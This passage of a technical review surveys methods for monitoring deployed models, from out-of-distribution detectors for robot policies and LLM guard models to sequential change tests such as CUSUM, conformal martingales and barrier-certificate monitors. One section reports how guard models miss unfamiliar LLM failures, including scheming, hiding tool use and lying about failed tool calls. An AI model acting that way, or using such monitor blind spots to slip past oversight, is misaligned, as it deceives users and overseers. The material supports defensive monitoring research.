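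In 24 tests with noise that carried over from one step to the next, the two-statistic detector averaged an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for DEXTER and 0.60 for the dynamics model. It beat DEXTER in 16 tests and tied in one. Aljaafari and colleagues claim that it beat the dynamics model in all 24, but their tables show one exception, where the dynamics model scored 0.87 and the detector 0.82. The comparison somewhat favours the new detector, because they tuned one of its settings on another 100 runs.

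The two-statistic detector lost its advantage when something altered the arm's actions or pushed on the arm. In Reacher, the dynamics model scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on four of the five severe faults, while the two-statistic detector scored between 0.65 and 0.72. Those faults change what an action does, and the two statistics do not use actions. However, the dynamics model did little better than chance in Reacher when correlated noise disturbed the actions and states, and it is unclear why.

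### Unfamiliar failures in language models

Companies often pair a language model with a guard model, a classifier that flags unsafe conversations. Its design conditions are the kinds of harm in its training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark for measuring how guard models perform outside those conditions. Commercial guard models have already trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. In one, a tool call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. Tool calls in the training data always succeeded and were labelled "safe".

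Feng and colleagues set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The guard model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, then caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but far fewer of the new ones. They also used two OOD scores: Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard model's internal activations, and perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the words in a given conversation. They added a multiple of the OOD score to the guard's score, choosing the largest multiple that did not reduce the number of familiar unsafe conversations caught. The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught.

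| Failure | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

Feng and colleagues report that the average detection rate rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven new kinds alone, it rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the best monitor still missed about three in five. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than one, because their outputs were too similar for disagreement between them to be useful. Using a larger model was a poor substitute for an OOD score. In another model family, the best combination built on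 a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger.

The failures that nearly every monitor missed show the limits of these scores. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so one false sentence about a failed tool hardly changes it. The activations of familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Compared with the guard model alone, the Mahalanobis distance helped most with failures far from that line and less with sycophancy, which lay along it. The guard model apparently had not preserved the distinctions that would have separated sycophantic conversations from familiar ones.

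Adding the OOD scores also caused many false alarms. Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, and the guard model with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. After they added just 20 of these conversations to the data used to compute the distance, the rate fell to 7.6% with no loss in failures caught. This fix works for a change that developers have already found, but it presumably does nothing for the next unfamiliar language. Perplexity flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations and still provided most of the gain. A third option was to prompt an instruction-tuned model to rate its certainty that a conversation was acceptable. Combined with the guard model, this method flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations, but it caught fewer failures, 34.0% on average across the seven kinds.

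Training the guard model on more kinds of failure might make OOD scores unnecessary. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven kinds and tested them on the seventh. Training one model on a mix of kinds helped considerably with scheming and hidden tool use, but on most of the others it did little better than separate models each trained on one extra kind.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

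All these detectors rest on the premise that a model is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on others. Guérin and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error, and they tested how well a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch a model's errors. For two image classifiers and 27 sets of OOD images, they used the known labels to simulate a detector that rejected every OOD image and accepted the rest. When the OOD images showed kinds of object the classifier had no label for, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. When the OOD images were blurred, brightened or altered to deceive the classifier, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier got right.

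The detectors that are best at spotting unfamiliar images are not necessarily the best at spotting errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors on both tasks, and the rankings differed. They recommend judging detectors by the errors they catch. They also suggest leaving misclassified training images out when fitting a detector, so that it doesn't learn to treat them as normal. This raised the share of errors that one detector caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the proportion of its alarms that were correct.

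Dario and colleagues' runway detector allows a more direct test. Their OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any value is in the extreme tails of the training data. They compared this monitor with an OMS monitor, which rejects an image if the network's internal values fall outside the ranges they had for correct detections. The table shows the percentages of wrong and right answers that each monitor rejected, calculated from their results.

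| Test images | Network's error rate | OOD monitor: wrong / right answers rejected | OMS monitor: wrong / right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20 | 20 / 19 | 20 / 8 |
| Slightly brighter | 28 | 85 / 80 | 23 / 12 |
| Moderate fog | 26 | 76 / 79 | 22 / 12 |
| Moderate frosted-glass blur | 39 | 16 / 22 | 16 / 18 |
| Slight electronic noise | 32 | 100 / 100 | 12 / 17 |

Within each row, the OOD monitor rejected right answers about as often as wrong ones. On the unaltered images, the network was wrong on 21% of those that the monitor rejected and 20% of those that it accepted. The monitor was much better at detecting that the images had changed. It rejected almost every image with electronic noise, as an alarm for a faulty camera should, even though the network got most of them right. Dario and colleagues consider these rejections acceptable if such faults are rare. They also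 conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

The monitor is deliberately simple, and a better one might separate errors more sharply. That would count as a success for OOD detection only under some definitions. Dario and colleagues classify any monitor that uses the network's internal features as an OMS monitor, which would include most monitors based on the Mahalanobis distance.

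The same gap appears when a policy acts. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (*Can you trust your Agent?*, 2024) froze a policy that moved a box with a simulated robot arm and succeeded 99 times out of 100. They then changed the task in five ways. The policy succeeded 14 times when the box was twice as large in each dimension and 89 times when the box was close to the edge of the table. Three detectors, including the dynamics model, distinguished the changed runs from normal ones with an average AUROC of about 0.90.

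Haider and colleagues then asked whether the alarms would have prevented accidents, such as dropping the box on the floor. They replayed each accident to find the last moment at which freezing the arm would have avoided it, typically 10 to 20 steps beforehand. With thresholds set on normal data, the detectors raised an alarm in time for only 52% to 65% of the preventable accidents. They also raised alarms in 81% to 85% of the changed runs that had no preventable accident. Results were worst with the heavy box, where even the dynamics model caught only 43% of accidents in time. The observations do not include the box's weight, so no detector could detect the change until the arm started moving the box.

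### What normal data alone can teach

Better scores might close some of these gaps, but learning theory limits what any score can do. A detector has to learn the boundary of normal inputs from normal examples alone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) traces this problem to 1987, when Natarajan remarked that if the data can follow any distribution, a bad enough one can make every learning algorithm fail.

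*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) presents a line of theorems that began with a 2022 paper. A detector trains on normal inputs and then has to sort a mixture of normal and unfamiliar ones. The task is learnable if, given enough normal data, the detector's error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error in every allowed case of unfamiliar inputs.

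The simplest obstacle is that unfamiliar inputs can overlap with normal ones. Suppose a tenth of normal inputs fall in some region. The best detector might reject everything in that region if every unfamiliar input also falls there, but it accepts everything in the region if none do. The normal training data are the same in both cases, however much is collected, so a detector has to treat the region the same way in both and will do badly in at least one.

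The 2022 work showed that no detector from a family of limited complexity can succeed in every case, even if normal and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the restriction on complexity and let the amount of data needed vary from case to case. The task was still impossible, which disproved one of the earlier conjectures. Any finite sample has gaps, and an input that falls in a gap could be either unfamiliar or a normal input that has not come up yet.

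They also show that the task becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some distance τ from every possible normal one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer normal ones as the examples fill the space. If the normal inputs also fit within a region of known size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. The task is also learnable if the two distributions don't overlap and one has a sufficiently smooth density.

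"Enough" may be a very large number. If each feature is divided into ten intervals, two features give 100 grid cells to fill, and the 25 numbers in the robot arm's observation give 10²⁵. Real data occupy a tiny part of such a space, which is probably one reason detectors work. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks have such convenient properties. Fang and colleagues also note that some conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. But an engineer who relies on a gap of τ is still making an assumption about inputs that nobody has collected.

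*Removable Defects* (2026) describes a different limit, which applies when the detector has the same restriction as the system it watches. No alarm rule can replace information the detector never receives, as with the Seaquest check on diver pickups. In the two-feature example, a detector that receives only the first feature places both points at a distance of 1.5.

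## Detecting a change from a stream of observations

A single input above a monitor's threshold does little to prove that conditions have changed, even if 99% of normal inputs stay below it. Suppose a change would push 20% of inputs over the threshold, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has already happened. One input over the threshold raises that chance only to about 2%.

A monitor that runs indefinitely needs a rule that adds up evidence across inputs and accounts for repeated checks. Waiting for more alarms from the same threshold isn't enough, because false alarms accumulate even when nothing has changed. If each input has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n independent inputs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 inputs and over 99% after 500. A stricter threshold only delays the false alarm. Repeating an ordinary significance test on the average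 of all the data so far has the same flaw, because random fluctuations eventually carry the average past any fixed significance level.

### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the best-known rule, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. Suppose a strategy succeeds in 90% of its runs, a change would cut this to 50%, and someone records whether each run succeeded. Each outcome x favours one rate over the other by the log-likelihood ratio

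ℓ(x) = ln [P_after(x) / P_before(x)].

A failure scores ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, and a success scores ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59.

If engineers knew that a change could only have come at run k, they would add up the scores from run k onwards. They don't know k, so CUSUM uses whichever starting run gives the largest total. It doesn't have to try them all. Once the total from some starting run drops below zero, starting afresh gives a larger one, so the old total can go. The calculation reduces to

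S ← max(0, S + ℓ(x)),

with an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

With h = ln 100, or about 4.6, three failures in a row bring S to 4.83 and raise the alarm, but three failures with one success among them bring it only to 4.24. After the change, S rises by an average of 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51 per run, so it reaches the threshold after about nine runs. Four or five of those runs are failures, and that number of failures is the D in the earlier cost comparison. Before the change, S falls by 0.37 per run on average but cannot go below zero, so later failures don't have to cancel out a long series of successes.

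The average time to a false alarm is at least e^h, or 100 runs. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio counted from any given starting run averages 1. The sum of these ratios over all starting runs therefore grows by an average of 1 per run, and needs at least 100 runs on average to reach 100. CUSUM uses the largest ratio instead of the sum, so it can't reach 100 sooner. (A rule that raises the alarm on the sum is called the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure.) The actual average here is more than 500 runs, so the bound is loose.

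In 1971 Gary Lorden showed that no rule with the same average time to a false alarm can have a much shorter worst-case delay when that time is long. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal in this sense. The delay is roughly

ln(average time to a false alarm) / KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average score per run after the change, or 0.51 in the example. Making the guaranteed time to a false alarm ten times longer therefore costs only about four and a half more runs of delay.

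The optimality result assumes independent runs and known distributions before and after the change. The distribution after the change is harder to know. If the success rate falls but stays above about 73%, the monitor designed for 50% sees S drop on average, and any alarm is mostly due to chance. At 80%, for example, the average drop is 0.15 per run. Engineers can design the monitor for 80% instead, but at the same threshold it then takes close to 100 runs to detect a fall to 80% and about 16 to detect a fall to 50%.

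### Betting that something has changed

CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, since its guarantee covers only the average time until one. Where false alarms are very harmful, engineers may prefer to limit the chance of ever raising one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that no monitor can both limit this chance and have a finite average time to a false alarm. If there is some chance that it never raises one, the average is infinite.

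Conformal test martingales meet the stricter standard and don't require knowing the distribution before or after the change. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vladimir Vovk and colleagues proposed running them alongside a deployed predictor to detect when it needs retraining.

The monitor first gives each observation a score, which can be any of the measures of unfamiliarity for single inputs. It then ranks the new score among all the scores so far:

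p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / (number of scores),

where the new score counts as equal to itself and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The highest of 100 scores gets a p-value of at most 0.01. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Next, imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the p-values are not spread evenly. One possible bet multiplies the stake by

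f(p) = 0.5 × p^(−0.5).

This is a fair bet, because the average of f over evenly spread p-values is 1. It pays 5 times the stake when p is 0.01, breaks even at 0.25 and halves the stake at 1. The gambler bets everything they have each round, so the returns multiply. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row turn 1 into 125.

The monitor raises an alarm when the stake M reaches 1/α. With α = 0.01 the threshold is 100, so those three p-values would be enough. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the false alarms:

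P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

In a fair game, no stopping plan has an average payout above the starting stake. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 100 can therefore get there at most 1% of the time, because otherwise the plan would pay more than 1 on average. A process like M, whose average value is at most 1 under every stopping plan, is called an e-process. Engineers can check it after every observation and stop whenever they like, and the guarantee still holds.

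### Late changes and contamination

A fair bet like the one above usually loses. It multiplies the stake by 1 on average only because rare large wins offset many small losses. A typical stake shrinks by about 18% with each normal observation. After 100 normal observations, it has fallen from 1 to around four billionths, and the gambler needs 12 p-values of 0.01 to get back to 1. After 1,000, the gambler needs about 120.

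Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this can make the detection delay grow in proportion to the time before the change. In one of their examples, the delay is at least about 9% of that time, so detecting a change that comes after a million observations would take at least about 90,000 more. Their remedy is to start a new bet at every step, so that one begins just after the change, without the accumulated losses. In a simulation with α = 0.05, this detected the changes that occurred latest about 350 times faster.

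Applying CUSUM to the stake also helps, because it compares the current stake with its lowest earlier value. But this gives only the weaker guarantee about the average time to a false alarm, and detection can still be slow if the bets are poorly suited to the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct cases where the delay grows with the square root of the guaranteed time, although the best possible delay grows only with its logarithm.

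The second problem is contamination. The monitor adds each new score to the set it uses for ranking, so scores from after a change gradually start to look normal. If the set starts with 300 normal scores and every score after the change is higher than all of them, the first new score gets a p-value below 0.004. After 300 new scores, the p-values range from 0 to about 0.5, and after 2,700 they range from 0 to 0.9. With the bet above, the stake starts to shrink again once the old scores make up less than about a third of the set.

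A change this extreme would trigger the alarm long before then. A subtle change gives weaker evidence per observation, and that evidence may fade before the stake reaches the threshold. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a change at step 300. The average p-value moved sharply away from 0.5, then drifted back as the new scores accumulated.

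### Ranking against a fixed reference set

The obvious fix, ranking each new score only against a set of normal scores collected in advance, breaks the guarantee. A finite sample is always slightly off, so if the reference scores happen to be a little low, new scores will keep tending to rank high. A gambler who learns this can win steadily even though nothing has changed. When Shaer and colleagues tried this method, the false-alarm rate rose above α, especially with small reference sets.

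They repair the method by charging for the uncertainty. Their bet multiplies the stake by

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε,

where η sets the direction and size of the bet and ε is a limit on how far the reference set's ranks can be from the true ones. The standard limit is ε = √[ln(2/δ) / 2n] for n reference scores, and it holds with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, ε is 0.043, so the gambler gains only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than that. With 20 reference scores, the difference has to exceed 0.30. The δ also adds to the risk. If α and δ are both 5%, the overall chance of a false alarm is limited to just under 10%, not 5%.

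Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the charge by working out the exact odds. The n reference scores divide the line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the chance that the next score falls in gap j is

(1 + N_j) / (n + t),

where N_j is the number of earlier new scores in that gap and t is the position of the next one. With three reference scores there are four gaps, each with a chance of 1/4. If the first new score lands in the top gap, that gap's chance rises to 2/5 and each of the others falls to 1/5. A gap that catches a score is probably a wide one, so the formula already allows for a lopsided reference set. Betting against these odds is fair, and Ville's inequality then holds at α with nothing added.

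The gain is largest with few reference scores. Kuang and Xia tested the methods on CIFAR-10-C, a standard collection of small, corrupted photographs. The score was a classifier's uncertainty about each image. They set α at 0.05 and counted how many severely corrupted images were needed to trigger an alarm in 80% of the trials.

| Reference images | Predictive rank martingale | Standard martingale | Shaer and colleagues' method |
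|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

With 1,000 reference scores and simulated data, the rank martingale needed only 10% to 23% fewer observations than Shaer and colleagues' method.

In most of these tests, the change came at or soon after the start. A fixed reference set prevents contamination but doesn't stop the stake from shrinking during a long quiet period. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) measured this effect for Shaer and colleagues' method. The median delay in detecting one simulated change was 24 observations when the change came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations.

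Their own method divides the initial stake among gamblers who start at different times and hold cash until then. Later starters get smaller shares, but the shares shrink slowly. A gambler who starts after 8,000 observations gets about a millionth of the stake, which 20 doublings make up for. The method needs no tuning apart from α and δ. In a test with 1,000 reference images and α = 0.05, severe corruption began after 8,000 normal photographs. The method detected it after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. It caught 82% of the changes within 100 images, while the two older martingales caught none.

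In these experiments, the new method's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, while the standard martingale's reached 10% in one group of image tests. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with the rank martingale, so it is unclear which detects a change faster after a long quiet period.

They also prove that if a monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change, even if it knows both distributions. CUSUM avoids this growth only because its guarantee is weaker.

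### Tests on deployed models

To reduce needless alarms, the monitor introduced in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to adapt to mild changes in the inputs before it raises an alarm. It estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and weights the earlier scores accordingly. If a hospital's patients become somewhat younger, for example, the monitor compares new cases mainly with those of earlier young patients.

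A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main one does, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. In a test on images, the standard martingale raised an alarm when fewer than half had become slightly brighter. WATCH did not, but it did raise an alarm when 70% were much brighter.

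Prinster and colleagues then changed the relation between inputs and answers in three datasets, with α = 0.01. WATCH raised the alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, while a sequential test that tracked the model's errors directly took 537, 603 and 803. The standard martingale was as fast as WATCH, so the weights reduce needless alarms without speeding up detection. WATCH lost much of its advantage over error tracking under a weaker guarantee, an average of 20,000 observations before a false alarm. It then took 102, 156 and 143 observations, and the best error-tracking method took 111, 154 and 193.

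WATCH's main score compares each prediction with the correct answer, so the answers have to arrive soon after the predictions. Prinster and colleagues found that early versions of their proof for WATCH omitted an assumption about how past data may influence later data, and they published a counterexample with three observations. They report that the correction does not affect the experiments. Once WATCH starts adapting, it stops adding scores to its comparison set. Shaer and colleagues later showed that a fixed set can cause extra false alarms if nothing corrects for it.

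*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a simpler monitor on four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). In 86.8% of 800 tests, it raised an alarm after the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

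These changes were obvious. The normal prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so the monitor was mainly detecting a different mix of prompts. The test did not show whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

A sliding window also has no guarantee that lasts indefinitely. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 simulated streams without a change, which controls false alarms only over streams of similar length and content. Of 200 further streams per classifier, 2.0% to 9.5% raised a false alarm, compared with 0% to 1.0% for a martingale. When the normal traffic was more varied than the calibration data, false alarms became 5.4 times as common.

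The scores sent to a change detector can fail without warning. Leong used reasoning models as safety monitors and capped their replies at 16 tokens. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score in 100 attempts. Software that reads an empty reply as a default score would send the detector the same value each time, which could hide a real change.

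### False alarms, not misses

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee detection, so even a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Whether a martingale detects a change depends on the score and the bet, and a poor choice of either can hide the change completely.

For example, Kuang and Xia's first rank martingale bets on whether new scores tend to rank high or low. When they spread the scores out without moving their centre, the high and low ranks cancelled out. After 1,000 observations, this martingale, the standard one and Shaer and colleagues' method had each detected almost none of the changes. A second rank martingale, which bets on whether scores fall in the tails or near the middle, detected nearly all of them. Splitting the stake between the two bets has little downside and covers both kinds of change, but a third kind could still go undetected.

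A small reference set also limits what any method can detect. Suppose 20 reference scores come from a bell curve, and every score in deployment comes from the same curve shifted by half a standard deviation. By Kuang and Xia's formula, no method that limits false alarms to 5% for every possible distribution can detect this shift more than 72% of the time, however long it runs. More deployment data makes the estimate of current conditions more precise, but the earlier conditions must still be estimated from the same 20 scores.

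Even the limit on false alarms depends on the scores being exchangeable, but successive observations from a running system often overlap. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use. Two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so one surprising value affects many scores in a row. In a simulation where nothing changed and α was 0.05, an average of at most 3 in 60 runs should have raised an alarm, but 58 or 59 did when forecasts overlapped, compared with 2 or 3 when each forecast had fresh errors.

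In the simulation, using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee when the scoring rule was fixed and correct. On real data, the standard martingale raised alarms in all 180 runs, and spacing out the forecasts made alarms much rarer. An agent's successive steps overlap in a similar way, so scoring each complete run once is probably safer than scoring every step, though it slows detection.

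Han and colleagues also found that a fixed model can be easier to monitor than one that keeps learning. After a lasting change, a component that corrected the forecasts adapted within 96 steps, and its errors soon looked normal again. The frozen model's errors stayed high, so the change remained visible in them.

### Betting against a safety certificate

Some monitors avoid the need for exchangeable scores by testing a specific claim about what should happen next. A barrier certificate is a function B meant to show that a controller keeps a system, such as a drone, within a set of safe states. It has to satisfy three conditions:

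- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state, the average value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value.

Together these make B behave like the stake in a fair or losing game, so Ville's inequality applies again. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from x₀ is at most B(x₀). If B(x₀) is 0.05, the chance of staying safe is at least 95%.

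When engineers learn B from data, they can check the first two conditions from the function itself. The third depends on how the system moves, so wind, wear or a heavier load can make it false. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, bet against it. At each step, their monitor multiplies its stake by

1 + λ[B(next state) − B(current state)],

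where it chooses λ ≥ 0 from earlier steps of the same episode, small enough that the factor can't become negative. If the certificate holds, the average factor is at most 1, and an alarm at 1/α is false in at most a fraction α of episodes. Suppose B rises by 0.02 at every step and λ is 10. The stake then grows by 20% per step and passes 20, the threshold for α = 0.05, at the 17th step.

This needs no reference set and no model of the system's movements, and successive states may depend on one another. However, the stake resets to 1 at the start of every episode, so the guarantee applies to each episode separately. Over 1,000 episodes with α = 0.05, it allows up to 50 false alarms on average. Where episodes have a fixed length, Cao, Wu and colleagues can also raise the threshold early in an episode and lower it towards 1/α by the end, or favour early detection and accept more false alarms.

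They also tested the monitor on a learned policy that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot actions. The monitor reduced the number of unsafe runs when combined with a predefined intervention after an alarm. Evaluating the certificate and the bet took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

An alarm from this monitor is evidence that the certificate no longer describes the system. It does not necessarily mean that the system is about to become unsafe, since the robot may be far from any hazard when B starts to drift upwards. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence of safety, because the monitor tests the third condition only in the states that the system visits.

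## Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

A monitor with a strict limit on false alarms can still waste its operators' time, because the limits in the previous section apply when nothing has changed. In deployment something is nearly always changing, and many changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small network to read clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that they had blurred, moved sideways or covered with a zigzag line. All three changes were easy to see, but only moving the digits, arguably the mildest to the human eye, consistently raised the error rate by more than the limit of ten percentage points.

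Knowing the kind of change isn't enough to tell whether it is harmful either. Suppose a model gets 95% of common cases and 70% of rare ones right, and a fifth of the cases are rare, so its overall accuracy is 90%. If rare cases drop to one in twenty, accuracy rises to almost 94%, but if they grow to half, it falls to 82.5%. A detector that compares inputs could raise an alarm for either change.

A change is harmful if it raises the strategy's loss, a number that records how badly each run went, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The loss often becomes known late or not at all. A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

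### Tracking the loss

The monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose compares two cautious estimates. From test cases with known outcomes, it computes an upper bound U on the original average loss. In deployment, it keeps a lower bound L_t on the average loss over the first t runs, and it raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that users will tolerate. Each bound has a small chance of being wrong, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two. The loss must stay within known limits and the runs must be independent, but conditions can drift in any way.

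For example, suppose a strategy failed in 100 of 1,000 test runs, and its users will tolerate five more percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality gives U = 14.3% at 97.5% confidence, so the alarm line is 19.3%. For L_t, the monitor can take the failure rate so far and subtract

0.05 + 9.2/t,

an allowance that is large enough for every t at once, again with 97.5% confidence. If the strategy now fails in 40% of runs, L_t crosses the line after about 59 runs. At 30% it takes about 162. A failure rate of 20% is also more than the users will tolerate, but L_t then settles at about 15% and the alarm will probably never sound. Tighter bounds shrink this blind spot. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, also with 1,000 test cases, a bound that adapts to how much the losses vary needed a margin of only about 2.5 points above the observed loss, compared with 4.3 here.

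Averaging over the whole deployment makes the monitor slow to detect late changes. If 1,000 normal runs come before the rise to 30%, the average takes another 333 runs to pass 15%, and the alarm comes after about 2,670. One remedy is to start a new test at every run and stop at the first alarm from any of them, but this gives only the weaker guarantee about the average time to a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats the task as finding the moment of change, and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger.

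Whether a change is harmful also depends on what users require of the model. In another test, Podkopaev and Ramdas had a classifier give a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the set had to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. Fog did less harm when they required 95%, because the classifier then gave larger sets.

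### When every outcome is visible

An average over past runs can look acceptable while the strategy is currently failing. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test whether the expected loss has exceeded a limit c at any step. They use a bet like those in the previous section, which multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(z − c),

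where z is the latest loss and the monitor chooses λ from earlier outcomes. If the expected loss never exceeds c, the stake has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The runs don't have to be independent, and the change can take any form.

With c = 15% and λ = 1.2, each failure multiplies the stake by 2.02 and each success by 0.82. If the strategy fails in 30% of runs, the stake typically reaches 20, the threshold for δ = 0.05, after about 42 runs. That is far fewer than the 162 runs in the earlier example, partly because c is a fixed limit and needs no margin for uncertainty about the original loss.

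Timans and colleagues tested the method on a detector of unfamiliar photographs, a classifier of satellite images and a model that predicts wear in a ship's turbine. They ran each at about a hundred decision thresholds and monitored each threshold separately. The limits on loss and false alarms were both 10%. The table shows the average number of steps between the loss passing its limit and the alarm, when each monitor used the last 50 outcomes. The simple average doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms, so the table also shows the share of thresholds at which it raised them in more than 10% of trials. The last column is for a test based on the kind of bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas use.

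| Test | Simple average: delay | Simple average: settings with too many false alarms | Betting test: delay | Bound-based test: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar photographs | 77 | 71% | 349 | 833 |
| Satellite images | 101 | 6% | 239 | 334 |
| Ship's turbine | 146 | 9% | 394 | 1,077 |

The betting test raised no false alarms in these trials and was the faster of the two tests with a guarantee. But it requires the outcome of each prediction before the next one. Its guarantee also applies to each setting separately, so with a hundred settings and δ = 0.1, up to ten false alarms would be unsurprising. No guarantee covers an operator who keeps switching to a setting that has not yet raised an alarm.

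This monitor is also slow to detect changes that come late. It bets nothing while the average past loss is below c, so a long good record delays its first bet. On the turbine data, the average delay was 1,416 steps when the monitor used all past outcomes and 419 when it used only the last 200. Timans and colleagues warn that a short window makes false alarms more likely. They also note that their method offers no assurance about the future. If conditions were constant, enough good outcomes could certify a setting permanently, but when conditions can change at any step, a good record shows only that the setting worked in the past.

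### Falling rewards in multi-step tasks

A policy that controls a robot usually receives a reward at every step. Testing only each episode's total reward avoids the dependence between steps but wastes information, because some steps are much noisier than others.

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, weight the steps instead. For a list X of the rewards in an episode, they compute

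s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards in normal episodes and 1 is a list of ones. A low s is evidence of deterioration. Suppose an episode has two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both by 1. The total falls by 2, which is only 0.2 of its standard deviation. The formula gives the noisy step a hundredth of the weight, and s falls by a full standard deviation, so the weighted test needs about 25 times fewer episodes for the same strength of evidence. If the rewards follow a normal distribution and the fault lowers every step equally, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more.

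The tests set their alarm threshold by resampling whole episodes from a record of normal behaviour, which preserves the dependence between steps. In three simulated control tasks, they detected every increase in the penalty for control actions, usually within a few episodes. In the pendulum task, where some steps were up to 100,000 times as variable as others, a test of the average reward missed the deterioration even when that penalty tripled.

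However, a weighted sum of rewards can differ from the reward the policy earns. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum, their weighted test could raise an alarm even though the average reward had risen. They regard this as early warning, but the alarm is needless if the reward measures everything users care about. With a longer pendulum, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, a kind of change the weighted test misses. Running it alongside two standard tests worked reasonably well in every scenario. None of these tests includes a tolerance for small losses, which Greenberg and Mannor leave to future work.

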